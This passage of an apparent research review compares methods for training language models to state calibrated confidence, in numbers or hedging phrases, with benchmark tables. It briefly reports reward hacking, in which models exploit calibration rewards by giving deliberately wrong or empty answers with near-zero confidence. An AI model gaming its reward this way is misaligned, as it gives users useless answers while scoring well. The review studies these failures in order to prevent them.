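| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

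The classifier was nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA, but on the new datasets it lost much more of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones than RLCR did. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why RLCR transferred better: the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy changes, and the model can draw on the same internal features that produced the answer.

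They directly tested only the effect of the written reasoning. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on the new sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the correctness-only model only lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. They also tried giving half a point for "I don't know", which resembles the remedy Kalai and colleagues propose for guessing. The model trained this way had an ECE of 0.35 on the new sets. Such a reward teaches a model to judge whether its confidence is above or below one threshold, but gives it no reason to distinguish 60% from 90%.

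Part of the RLCR model's skill comes from noticing missing evidence. Its AUROC was 0.69 on the HotpotQA test questions in the table, which all came with both necessary paragraphs, and 0.80 on new questions with the same mixture of missing paragraphs as in training. Missing text is visible in the question, so a model can learn to lower its confidence when it sees a gap, without detecting any error in its own answer.

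### Comparison with a constant forecast

An ECE of 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but still large. As in the tests of GPT-3, the best constant confidence for each test set gives a stricter comparison. The last column of this table shows that constant's Brier score, which is a(1 − a) for a model with accuracy a.

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | ECE | AUROC | RLCR Brier | Best constant's Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
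| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

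RLCR clearly beats the constant only on TriviaQA, but choosing that constant for each set requires an answer key. The best single constant for all six sets would score 0.246, and writing "50%" every time scores exactly 0.25 on any set. RLCR's average of 0.21 beats both. Its confidence is therefore informative on new tasks, but less so than knowing how hard each task is.

The model's ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct transfers better than its level of confidence. AUROC, which measures this ranking, is above 0.7 on four of the six sets, though on GPQA it is barely distinguishable from chance. The model's confidence changes far too little between sets. Assuming nearly all the calibration error on each set runs in one direction, average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of about 15 percentage points, while accuracy differed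 by 79 points.

On CommonsenseQA, RLCR was worse calibrated than the correctness-only model, which had an ECE of 0.09. The correctness-only model gave confidence levels between 85% and 100% on every question, which happened to fit its 91% accuracy on this dataset. But its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues also ran a check that needs no answer key. They sampled several responses to each question and added up the model's confidence in the different answers. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. For RLCR, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on new tasks, which means the model put too much confidence in contradictory answers.

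Performance on new tasks also depends on the training questions. Another RLCR model, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60 on five other datasets. Its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% confidence for every answer. The model trained on HotpotQA had a lower (better) Brier score on three of the four datasets used to test both models. Questions with evidence deliberately removed may teach something more general about doubt than mathematics problems do, but the two training sets differ in many other ways.

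Supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples before RLCR improved the mathematics model's Brier score on new tasks to 0.24, but its accuracy on those tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Rewarding Doubt and the log score

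*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR) makes a stronger claim about transfer. The researchers trained models on factual questions with a reward based on the log score. They report much better calibration, including on unseen tasks without further fine-tuning, which they take to suggest "the emergence of general confidence awareness".

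*Rewarding Doubt* uses the log score, which could lead a model to give wrong answers deliberately. An answer that is certain to be wrong avoids almost all of the penalty if the model states very low confidence. According to Damani and colleagues, the method clips the score to limit the penalty for a confident error, but clipping alone doesn't solve this problem. It is better to let the reward change only the part of the response that states confidence, so that training doesn't directly push the model towards a worse answer. Damani and colleagues credit *Rewarding Doubt* with showing that this can stabilise training and preserve accuracy.

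They demonstrated the difference in an adapted version, which used the Brier score and started from their correctness-only model. When the calibration reward applied to the whole response, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 0 because the model wrote empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. When it applied only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy was 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53, so the model had mostly learned a suitable average level of confidence.

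A separate team tested a closer adaptation of Rewarding Doubt in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They first trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics for correctness alone, then trained only its confidence. On eight datasets outside mathematics, this second stage reduced ECE from 0.52 to 0.24 and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.70.

The Brier score also halved, from 0.50 to 0.25, but stating 50% confidence in every answer would also have scored 0.25. The model was right on about 44% of these questions, so an overconfident model could greatly reduce its ECE just by lowering its confidence in every answer. The smaller gain in AUROC is better evidence that the model's confidence tracked something about individual answers, though it doesn't show what. "General confidence awareness" overstates this result. But the original claim concerns models trained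 on factual questions, and those may transfer better than a model trained on mathematics.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

RLCR's derivation shows that the best possible model is both accurate and calibrated, but Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals can still conflict during training. They prove that when a model is overconfident, but its more confident responses are right more often than its less confident ones, the change that most directly improves calibration partly opposes the change that most directly improves accuracy. For example, making the confident responses rarer would lower the model's average confidence, but would also remove correct answers.

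The proof is narrow in two ways. It treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although raising accuracy would also close the gap between them. Average confidence also falls in the proof because the model gives different responses, whereas a model that states its confidence can keep the same response and give a lower figure.

Their method, DCPO, separates the two goals by applying the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the confidence. The target confidence is a weighted average of the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of sampled answers to the same question that are right. If six of ten answers are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. These targets vary less than targets of 1 and 0.

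On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and beat RLCR by 4.3%. It also reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 before training to 0.128. In other comparisons, RLCR lost less accuracy or none.

| Comparison | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| *On the Pitfalls*, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |
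| CREDO experiments described below, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| CREDO experiments described below, code | 58.1% | 55.3% |

So the conflict is possible, but how much accuracy it costs depends on the experiment.

DCPO's reward may also encourage overconfidence. In the CREDO paper's formulation, the reward is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. In the example above, suppose the model can't tell its six right answers from its four wrong ones. Writing "60%" gives an average gap of 0.24, while writing "80%" gives 0.20, so the model would get a higher reward by overstating its confidence. This could be one reason why DCPO had a higher ECE than RLCR in the CREDO experiments, although it had a lower one on mathematics in *On the Pitfalls*.

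### Confidence that stays on a few values

Before any reward for calibration, Qwen3-8B and two other models wrote a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics questions. *On the Pitfalls* derives how much this weakens the effect of a reward. Let π be the probability that the model writes a particular figure, u the average reward for that figure, and J the average reward over all the figures it might write. The strength of the push towards the figure is

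π(u − J).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99 cases out of 100 and "30%" in one. Training's push towards "30%" is then 0.004. If the model already wrote "30%" in 20 cases out of 100, the push would be 0.068, about sixteen times stronger.

The same paper trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that its confidence figures stayed concentrated on a few common values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder mathematics set, than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. During training, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve, which suggests that the model mainly moved between those few values to match its average accuracy.

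For CalibSFT, the fine-tuning stage described earlier, the researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's correctness. About 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, so they balanced the examples to include equal numbers of each target value. The model learned to express confidence from all the responses, but learned reasoning only from the correct ones.

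CalibSFT alone reduced ECE outside mathematics from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence, but not which of its answers to unfamiliar questions called for it. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.71 and reduced ECE further, to 0.18. Starting with CalibSFT improved both measures for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. Outside mathematics, every method had a Brier score below 0.25 with this start, and none did without it.

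The researchers also trained a version that stated confidence as "low", "medium" or "high".

| Eight datasets outside mathematics | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CalibSFT then RLCR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CalibSFT then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Probability to two decimal places | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The words were therefore somewhat informative on new subjects, though a little less so than the numbers. But they were ratings given after an answer, like the five words that Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3, rather than hedges within it.

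### Reading confidence without asking for a number

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing confidence as text is part of the problem. A written figure is a random sample from several the model could have written. If a model writes "50%" half the time and "90%" the other half, the variation makes its Brier score 0.04 worse than if it always wrote the average, "70%". Training can reduce this variation by making the model write the same figure consistently. Fan and colleagues found that, in practice, models reused a few figures for both right and wrong answers.

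Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and looks at the probabilities the model gives them after its answer and analysis. The confidence is

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)).

If the model gives H a probability of 0.6 and L a probability of 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. This value can vary smoothly, and training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to sample a better number. Fan and colleagues use squared error against a target that, like DCPO's, mixes individual and group correctness.

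The researchers first tested how much information is lost by sampling a single confidence figure. Without retraining the other models, they replaced each written figure with an average over the digits the model could have written. On mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 for the correctness-only model and from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR, but it hardly changed their ECE. Some of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones was therefore already in the output probabilities, but matching the overall level of confidence to accuracy still required training.

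CREDO also transferred better between mathematics and code. Qwen3-8B, trained on code and tested on mathematics, had an ECE of 0.117 with CREDO, compared with 0.170 with RLCR and 0.205 with DCPO. Its Brier score was 0.142 with CREDO and 0.186 with RLCR, both far below the 0.25 it would get by always answering "50%". Confidence may carry over more easily between two subjects in which the model works through a solution than from mathematics to trivia.

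The smoother values also make it easier to discard doubtful answers. On mathematics, CREDO gave 372 usable confidence thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. Of the 80% of answers each model was most confident in, CREDO got 96.2% right and RLCR got 91.0%. CREDO was also more accurate overall, so better confidence estimates don't account for the whole difference.

A reader of ordinary text would see none of this unless the software displayed the value of c or turned it into words. People manage with a few common hedges, so it isn't necessarily a problem if a phrase takes only a few values, but it is a problem when right and wrong answers share the same values, as they often did here.

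### Confidence before and after reasoning

The right target for confidence also depends on when the model states it. Before reasoning, a model can estimate only its chance of solving the question, while afterwards it can estimate whether the particular answer it reached is right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state confidence at both points. They compared the confidence stated before reasoning with the share of sampled answers that were right, and the confidence stated afterwards with whether the model's particular answer was right.

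If a model solves a question in six of ten attempts, the first target is 0.6 in every attempt. The second is 1 in the successful attempts and 0 in the others. The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers and evaluated the second figure. They also trained versions with the two targets swapped. The table gives the ECE of the smaller model.

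| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| CALIBER, targets swapped | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |

The swapped version was slightly better calibrated than the normal one on mathematics, but worse on all three new sets and much worse on SimpleQA. Testing only on familiar questions would not have revealed this weakness. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to base the first figure on general signs of difficulty, which lets it use the second to assess the answer, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

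Reasoning changed the model's confidence in the right direction. On the new sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the two figures when its answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are small, so the second figure may mostly reflect confidence the model had already expressed in the first.

The larger model did badly when it stated its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics its ECE was 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER. It gave nearly the same confidence for every question, close to its average accuracy. On SimpleQA, where it got only 4.9% of the answers right, its ECE was 0.756.

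CALIBER's confidence was also much too high on SimpleQA, which asks obscure questions. The smaller model was right about 5% of the time, so giving every answer 5% confidence would have produced a Brier score of 0.05, better than CALIBER's 0.16. CALIBER did give somewhat higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67.

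## Can training make the words match the confidence?

The rewards just described mostly improve a number that the model writes after its answer. Chatbot users rarely see such a number and have to rely on phrases like "probably" or "I think". Converting the number into a phrase requires deciding how much confidence each phrase expresses, and readers differ about that. Some researchers train the model to write the hedges itself, while others leave the wording to a separate editing step.

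### From 0.7 to a sentence

Suppose a model answers that Woody Allen directed the film *Anything Else*, with a confidence of 0.70. To hedge this answer, researchers usually look up the number in a table of phrases. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur took their table from a survey of how people interpret probability words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) based theirs on a meta-analysis of such studies. These are some of the entries.

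| Phrase | Chaudhry and colleagues | Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 0.18–0.39 | 0.20–0.30 |
| "possible" | not listed | 0.40–0.55 |
| "probably", "I believe" | 0.63–0.74 | not listed |
| "likely" | 0.75–0.86 | 0.55–0.70 |
| "quite likely" | not listed | 0.70–0.80 |
| "certain" | 1.00 only | 0.90–1.00 |

Under the first table, 0.70 falls in the band for "probably", so the sentence becomes "The director was probably Woody Allen." Under the second table, it is at the top of the band for "likely", so the sentence becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen was the director."

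To score a trained model, Chaudhry and colleagues convert each phrase back to the middle of its band. "Probably" becomes 0.685, so converting the confidence to words and back changes it by only 0.015. But the two bands for "likely" don't overlap. A reader using the first table would take the second sentence to mean about 0.80, which is 0.10 above the model's confidence.

Each team also scores its models with the same table it used for training. The results therefore show whether a model has learned to use the phrases as its table prescribes. The words would match the model's confidence less well for readers who interpret the phrases differently.

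*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much readers differ. Five people rated how confident each of 10,000 hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of their most reliable raters' average for that level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, about a quarter, and only 1,622 sentences with three or more ratings. If all the raters had been alike and their ratings roughly bell-shaped, about two-thirds would have remained. Carelessness explains some of the loss, but probably not all. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

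They used ratings that passed this filter to train a small model that converts any hedged sentence into a number, so they didn't need a fixed list of phrases. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But they measured error against the ratings that remained after the filter removed most of the disagreement.

### What the training examples contain

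All three studies fine-tune models on answers with hedges added, but they get the confidence behind each hedge from different places.

Chaudhry and colleagues show the model a question and the model's own answer, and ask whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". They then correct it with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from these scores to the accuracy observed on 1,000 or 2,000 labelled questions. If answers with a score of 0.8 are right 70% of the time, the curve maps 0.8 to 0.7 and the phrase becomes "probably". The target confidence is therefore calibrated and, unlike the labels that Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3, can differ between two answers to the same type of question.

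Eikema and colleagues aim for faithfulness instead. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), samples ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a dataset about often obscure people and works. It measures the model's internal confidence in each answer by how well the other samples agree with it. A model that answers "Sydney" every time would therefore learn to write the false sentence "It is certain that the capital of Australia is Sydney." Eikema and colleagues accept this and leave correctness to the rest of training.

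Tao and colleagues also start from agreement, measuring how far ten answers to a question differ in meaning. They use this to sort each question into one of five levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. They then train the model on hedged sentences written by GPT-5 and three other commercial models. The prompt for these sentences includes the correct answer, so a model that has no idea how old a pianist was when he played at the White House learns to write that he was "maybe" 20, which is right. The hedge reflects the model's doubt about the question, but the answer comes from the prompt. Such examples could teach a model which questions call for a hedge, but they provide little information about which of its own answers need one.

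Chaudhry and colleagues also left out TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They had planned to use it, but found that the model's true-or-false judgements on it were poorly calibrated, even after correction. It would have been the hardest test of their method, because training on a model's own judgements can't teach it to hedge a misconception that it rates as true.

### Where the hedge goes

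Chaudhry and colleagues tested hedges placed before, within and after the answer on small and medium versions of Gemini 1.0, an older Google model, and found the lowest calibration error when the hedge came after. They suggest that a hedge in this position can't affect which answer the model gives. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with "I think" is consistent with this.

Eikema and colleagues found the opposite for faithfulness. They either had another model work the hedge into the sentence or added a short sentence such as "It is likely." On PopQA, hedging within the sentence scored higher for all three models they trained, for example 0.78 against 0.73 for OLMo2 13B. The researchers suggest that natural phrasing is easier to learn. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't settle which approach is better.

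In the woven sentences the hedge usually comes before the answer, which complicates one example. When the model answered the question about *Anything Else* several times, it attached "very likely", "quite likely" or "certain" to Woody Allen and "almost impossible" to another name. A rule based only on the question would give every name the same hedge, so the hedge seems to depend on the particular answer. But the model had already written "It is almost impossible that" before it chose the other name, and an unlikely name is a natural continuation of those words, so the hedge may have influenced the answer as much as the reverse.

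The phrase table also produces odd sentences at the bottom of the scale, because it maps numbers to phrases without distinguishing a doubtful guess from a denial. In the woven version, 54% of OLMo2 13B's answers to 932 PopQA questions contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". One answer was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The phrase matches the number, since few other samples agreed with this name. But a person with the same doubt would more likely say "I don't know, maybe Roger Michell", because calling an answer "almost impossible" amounts to rejecting it.

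### Results on other question sets

Chaudhry and colleagues report that hedges were well calibrated across model sizes, for both base models and models with further training. They tested each model on new questions from the dataset it had trained on, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to another dataset.

In FUT, Eikema and colleagues went a little further, training on PopQA and also testing on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. To calculate their score, cMFG, they sort answers into ten groups by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each group, and then average the ten results.

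| OLMo2 13B, cMFG | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Before training, asked to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| FUT, woven hedges | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| FUT, hedges at the end | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The scores hardly fall on the new sets, and accuracy drops by at most 3.6 points. (The accuracy measure only looks for the right name anywhere in the answer, so "It is impossible that" followed by the right name counts as correct.)

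Whether 0.77 is a good score depends on what a model could score without tracking its confidence. Eikema and colleagues put this at 0.5, which is right for a model that states every answer without hedging. But a model that attached a phrase meaning 50% to every answer would have an average gap of 0.25, and so score 0.75, if each group's average confidence were near the middle of its band. Grouping by confidence therefore doesn't remove the weakness of average faithfulness noted at the start. FUT models do vary their phrases, but a model that didn't could have achieved most of the gain from 0.53 to 0.77 on TriviaQA.

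They also trained a version that predicts a number directly, and it scored highest, at 0.81 on PopQA. Yet its predicted confidence never exceeded 0.80 on the 932 questions and was rarely near zero. Avoiding extreme values can raise this score even when some answers deserve them.

Tao and colleagues report AUROC, which a model can't raise by using the same confidence phrase for every answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on 200 questions from SimpleQA, the set of obscure facts, then tested it on the rest of SimpleQA and on NQ-Open, which they had not used for training.

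| Qwen3-8B, hedges only | SimpleQA, ECE | SimpleQA, AUROC | NQ-Open, ECE | NQ-Open, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Before training, asked to hedge | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| After training | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Training the model to hedge worked less well than asking it to on SimpleQA, but much better on NQ-Open, where the trained model's AUROC of 0.73 matched that of comparing ten samples. The NQ-Open result is the best evidence among the three studies that learned hedges can carry over to new questions. But the AUROC counts a refusal as zero confidence, and the training examples for the most uncertain questions were refusals. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning when to refuse rather than how to hedge.

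The tests changed much less than the word "unseen" implies.

| | Topic | Question format | Available phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Same dataset, new questions | Same | Same |
| Eikema and colleagues | Two other sets of factual questions | Still short questions with short answers | Same |
| Tao and colleagues | One other set of factual questions | Still short questions with short answers | No fixed list, and no request for new phrases |

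Eikema and colleagues call their new sets "not strictly out-of-domain" for this reason. They replaced the phrases with a list running from "highly improbable" to "definite", but retrained the model on the new list. The retrained model scored 0.80, about the same as before. This suggests that a model can learn almost any reasonable list, much as GPT-3 learned to use "john" and "tom". The result doesn't show that a model trained to write "likely" would use "good chance" in the same places if a user preferred that phrase.

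### Faithful numbers first, words afterwards

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to express its confidence as a number and use a second model to put that confidence into words. Their method, RLMF, uses reinforcement learning like the methods with scoring-rule rewards, but it mainly aims to match the number to the model's internal confidence. It also has the model judge its own performance.

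1. The model writes several responses to a question and puts a confidence figure after each sentence. Agreement among samples gives the internal confidence for that sentence.
2. Each response earns a reward for faithfulness and further rewards for correctness, calibration and format. Its advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average, and training makes responses with a higher advantage more probable.
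3. The procedure works out F, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close enough to the internal confidence. It also asks the model to predict this share, which gives F′.
4. The accuracy of the prediction is Z = 1 − (F′ − F)². If a response is more faithful than average, the procedure multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. It leaves the other responses alone.

For example, suppose responses A and B are both fully faithful by the count in step 3, so F = 1, and their faithfulness advantages are 0.20 and 0.18. The model predicts 0.4 for A and 1 for B. Z is then 0.64 for A and 1 for B, and the new advantages are 0.20 × 1.64 = 0.33 and 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. B now ranks above A because the model's prediction for B was more accurate. The idea is that a model that accurately predicts how well it is doing has a better chance of improving.

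Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including multiple-choice exams and mathematics. The table gives average scores on cMFG*, a revised version of cMFG that depends less on how a model's internal confidence is distributed.

| Average over ten datasets | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without step 4 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
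| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, numbers turned into words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 63%" matches Qwen3-8B's rise from 0.51 to 0.83 in the faithfulness of its numbers. This is a relative gain over a version of training that had made the model slightly worse. The gain over the untrained model is 54%. For Llama, RLMF improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by only 9%.

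Qwen did poorly without step 4 because what it learned failed to transfer. It scored 0.75 on PopQA, where it had trained, but only 0.20 on HaluEval, a hallucination-detection dataset. With RLMF it scored 0.85 on PopQA and 0.82 on HaluEval. Training on HaluEval, mathematics problems or unanswerable questions instead of PopQA gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81 for both models. These tests changed both the topic and the format of the questions, which the three fine-tuning studies did not, so they are much stronger evidence that the learned behaviour generalises.

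It is less clear that the self-judgement is responsible. A prediction that misses by 0.3 still gives a Z of 0.91, so unless the model judges itself very badly, step 4 nearly doubles the faithfulness advantage of every above-average response. Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks both this boost and the self-judgement, so the comparison in the table can't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues also found that the model's predictions improved during training. That could happen without better self-knowledge, because a model that always predicts success becomes more accurate as its success rate rises.

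FUT did worse here than in its own paper. It raised Qwen's average faithfulness but cut its accuracy from 55% to 38%. After FUT, Qwen scored 0.57 on PopQA, which was used in training, and 0.72 on the multiple-choice MMLU. These scores don't support Liu and colleagues' argument that FUT works mainly on questions like those it was trained on.

Liu and colleagues turn confidence numbers into words by sending the finished response to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompt includes suitable hedges for each sentence's confidence, along with details such as the intended audience, and asks for a natural rewrite. Human judges preferred the results to FUT's at least 95% of the time for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. The hedging phrases can also be changed without retraining the first model. But that model, which learned to be faithful, never writes a hedge itself, so RLMF's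 good transfer is evidence only about the numbers that Gemini converts into words.

### A phrase as a range of readings

An editor still needs to know what each phrase conveys. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* represents each phrase by a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that different readers might take the phrase to mean. The curve's two parameters, α and β, determine the average reading, α/(α + β), and their sum is larger when readers agree more closely.

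Beta(14, 6) and Beta(1.4, 0.6), for instance, both have a mean of 0.7, but their standard deviations are 0.10 and about 0.26, respectively. They would count as equal in a table of phrases, although a speaker who wants to convey 0.7 reliably should choose the first.

The method, RALC, changes the wording of an answer without training the model that gave it. It starts with a confidence distribution for the answer, based on its wording, its token probabilities or agreement among 20 samples. A correction fitted to labelled questions moves the mean closer to the observed accuracy without changing the spread. RALC then finds the 30 phrases with the nearest means and keeps the five whose whole distributions match best. Another model rewrites the answer using these phrases as a guide.

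The distributions come mostly from models. Three language models rated each phrase up to 180 times in sentences like "The neighbour is home", with human ratings from Tao and colleagues as a reference. The models' ratings correlate at 0.85 with the human averages, but those averages come from the data that had already lost most of its disagreement, so they can't confirm that the models reproduce the spread of human readings, which sets this method apart from a table. The same three models also rated the rewritten answers, so the correlation above 0.9 between intended and perceived confidence shows only that the editing works for these raters, and people may read the answers differently.

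The correction also worked on new datasets, though less well than one fitted on those datasets. When the correction used agreement among samples as its signal, fitting it on MMLU reduced calibration error by 31% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension set, and by 34% on TruthfulQA. Fitting it on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA themselves reduced the error by 59% and 45%, respectively. The researchers explain that the models were overconfident on all three sets, so a correction that lowers confidence on one helps on the others.

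Lowering confidence in this way doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. When RALC used only the original wording as its signal, the AUROC of the hedges on TruthfulQA went from 0.61 to 0.60. When it used agreement among samples, AUROC rose to 0.66 on TruthfulQA and from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU. These gains came from the extra information in the 20 samples. RALC has to generate new samples for every question because the answering model doesn't learn from them.

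## Do trained models learn one rule or many local ones?

Training often makes a model's confidence more accurate on datasets it hasn't seen, but this improvement doesn't show what carried over. The model could have learned one rule that applies to any question, or many local facts about where it does well, some of which happen to help elsewhere. Yax and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to separate these possibilities. They found that what carried over was more closely related to how settled the model was on an answer than to whether the answer was right.

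### Ten models, with whole topics held out

The researchers trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine), and a set of arithmetic problems that the researchers generated, such as "What is 48213 * 87?" MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, so there were five datasets in total.

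The researchers kept whole topics out of training. Models trained on MMLU-Pro saw no computer science, history or philosophy, and models trained on medicine saw no ophthalmology, physiology or skin conditions. Models trained on arithmetic saw no multiplication by a one-digit number. They did see multiplication by larger numbers and easy addition and subtraction, so their test questions were much closer to their training questions than philosophy is to physics. The researchers also chose the topics so that each model was about as accurate on the test questions as on the training questions. The average gap was between 0.7 and 4.4 percentage points, so a change in difficulty can't explain much of the results that follow.

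The model reads a question and its options but doesn't answer. A linear probe on its final activations produces a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts both the probe and a small set of added weights to bring that number closer to the model's accuracy. The trained copy can no longer answer questions with the added weights in place, so it predicts how well the original model would answer.

Accuracy here is the probability that the original model assigns to the correct option. Output consistency, defined earlier as 1 − H/log M, depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are. The table shows how the two differ on a four-option question where A is correct.

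| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

From top to bottom, accuracy falls steadily while consistency falls to zero and rises again. If a model's confidence follows consistency, a plot of confidence against accuracy should be U-shaped, with high confidence at both ends.

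### What the trained confidence followed

Before training, Yax and colleagues asked each model to write its chance of being right as a percentage. Across models and datasets, these percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out topics, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After training, the average correlation was 0.73.

That comparison overstates the effect of training, because the early figure is something the model wrote and the later one comes from a probe. Cacioli's work on Gemma showed that a model's activations can contain far more information about its errors than its written confidence does, so a probe might have done well even without the added weights. The researchers acknowledge the difference in format. It doesn't affect the rest of their results, which compare trained probes with each other. (A correlation also ignores the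 overall level of confidence, so 0.73 doesn't mean the models were well calibrated.)

On the held-out medical topics, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. The plot of confidence against accuracy was U-shaped because, on many questions, the model almost always chose the same wrong option but still predicted high accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level with four options. To do so, it would have needed some sign that its usual answer was wrong.

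On the held-out sums the pattern reversed, and confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). To compare the two correlations across all ten models, Yax and colleagues subtract the correlation with consistency from the correlation with accuracy. A positive difference means that confidence follows accuracy more closely.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average difference |
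|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | Held-out topics from the same dataset | −0.12 |
| Sums | Held-out sums from the same dataset | +0.27 |
| Sums | Held-out sums, both versions | +0.23 |
| Sums | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
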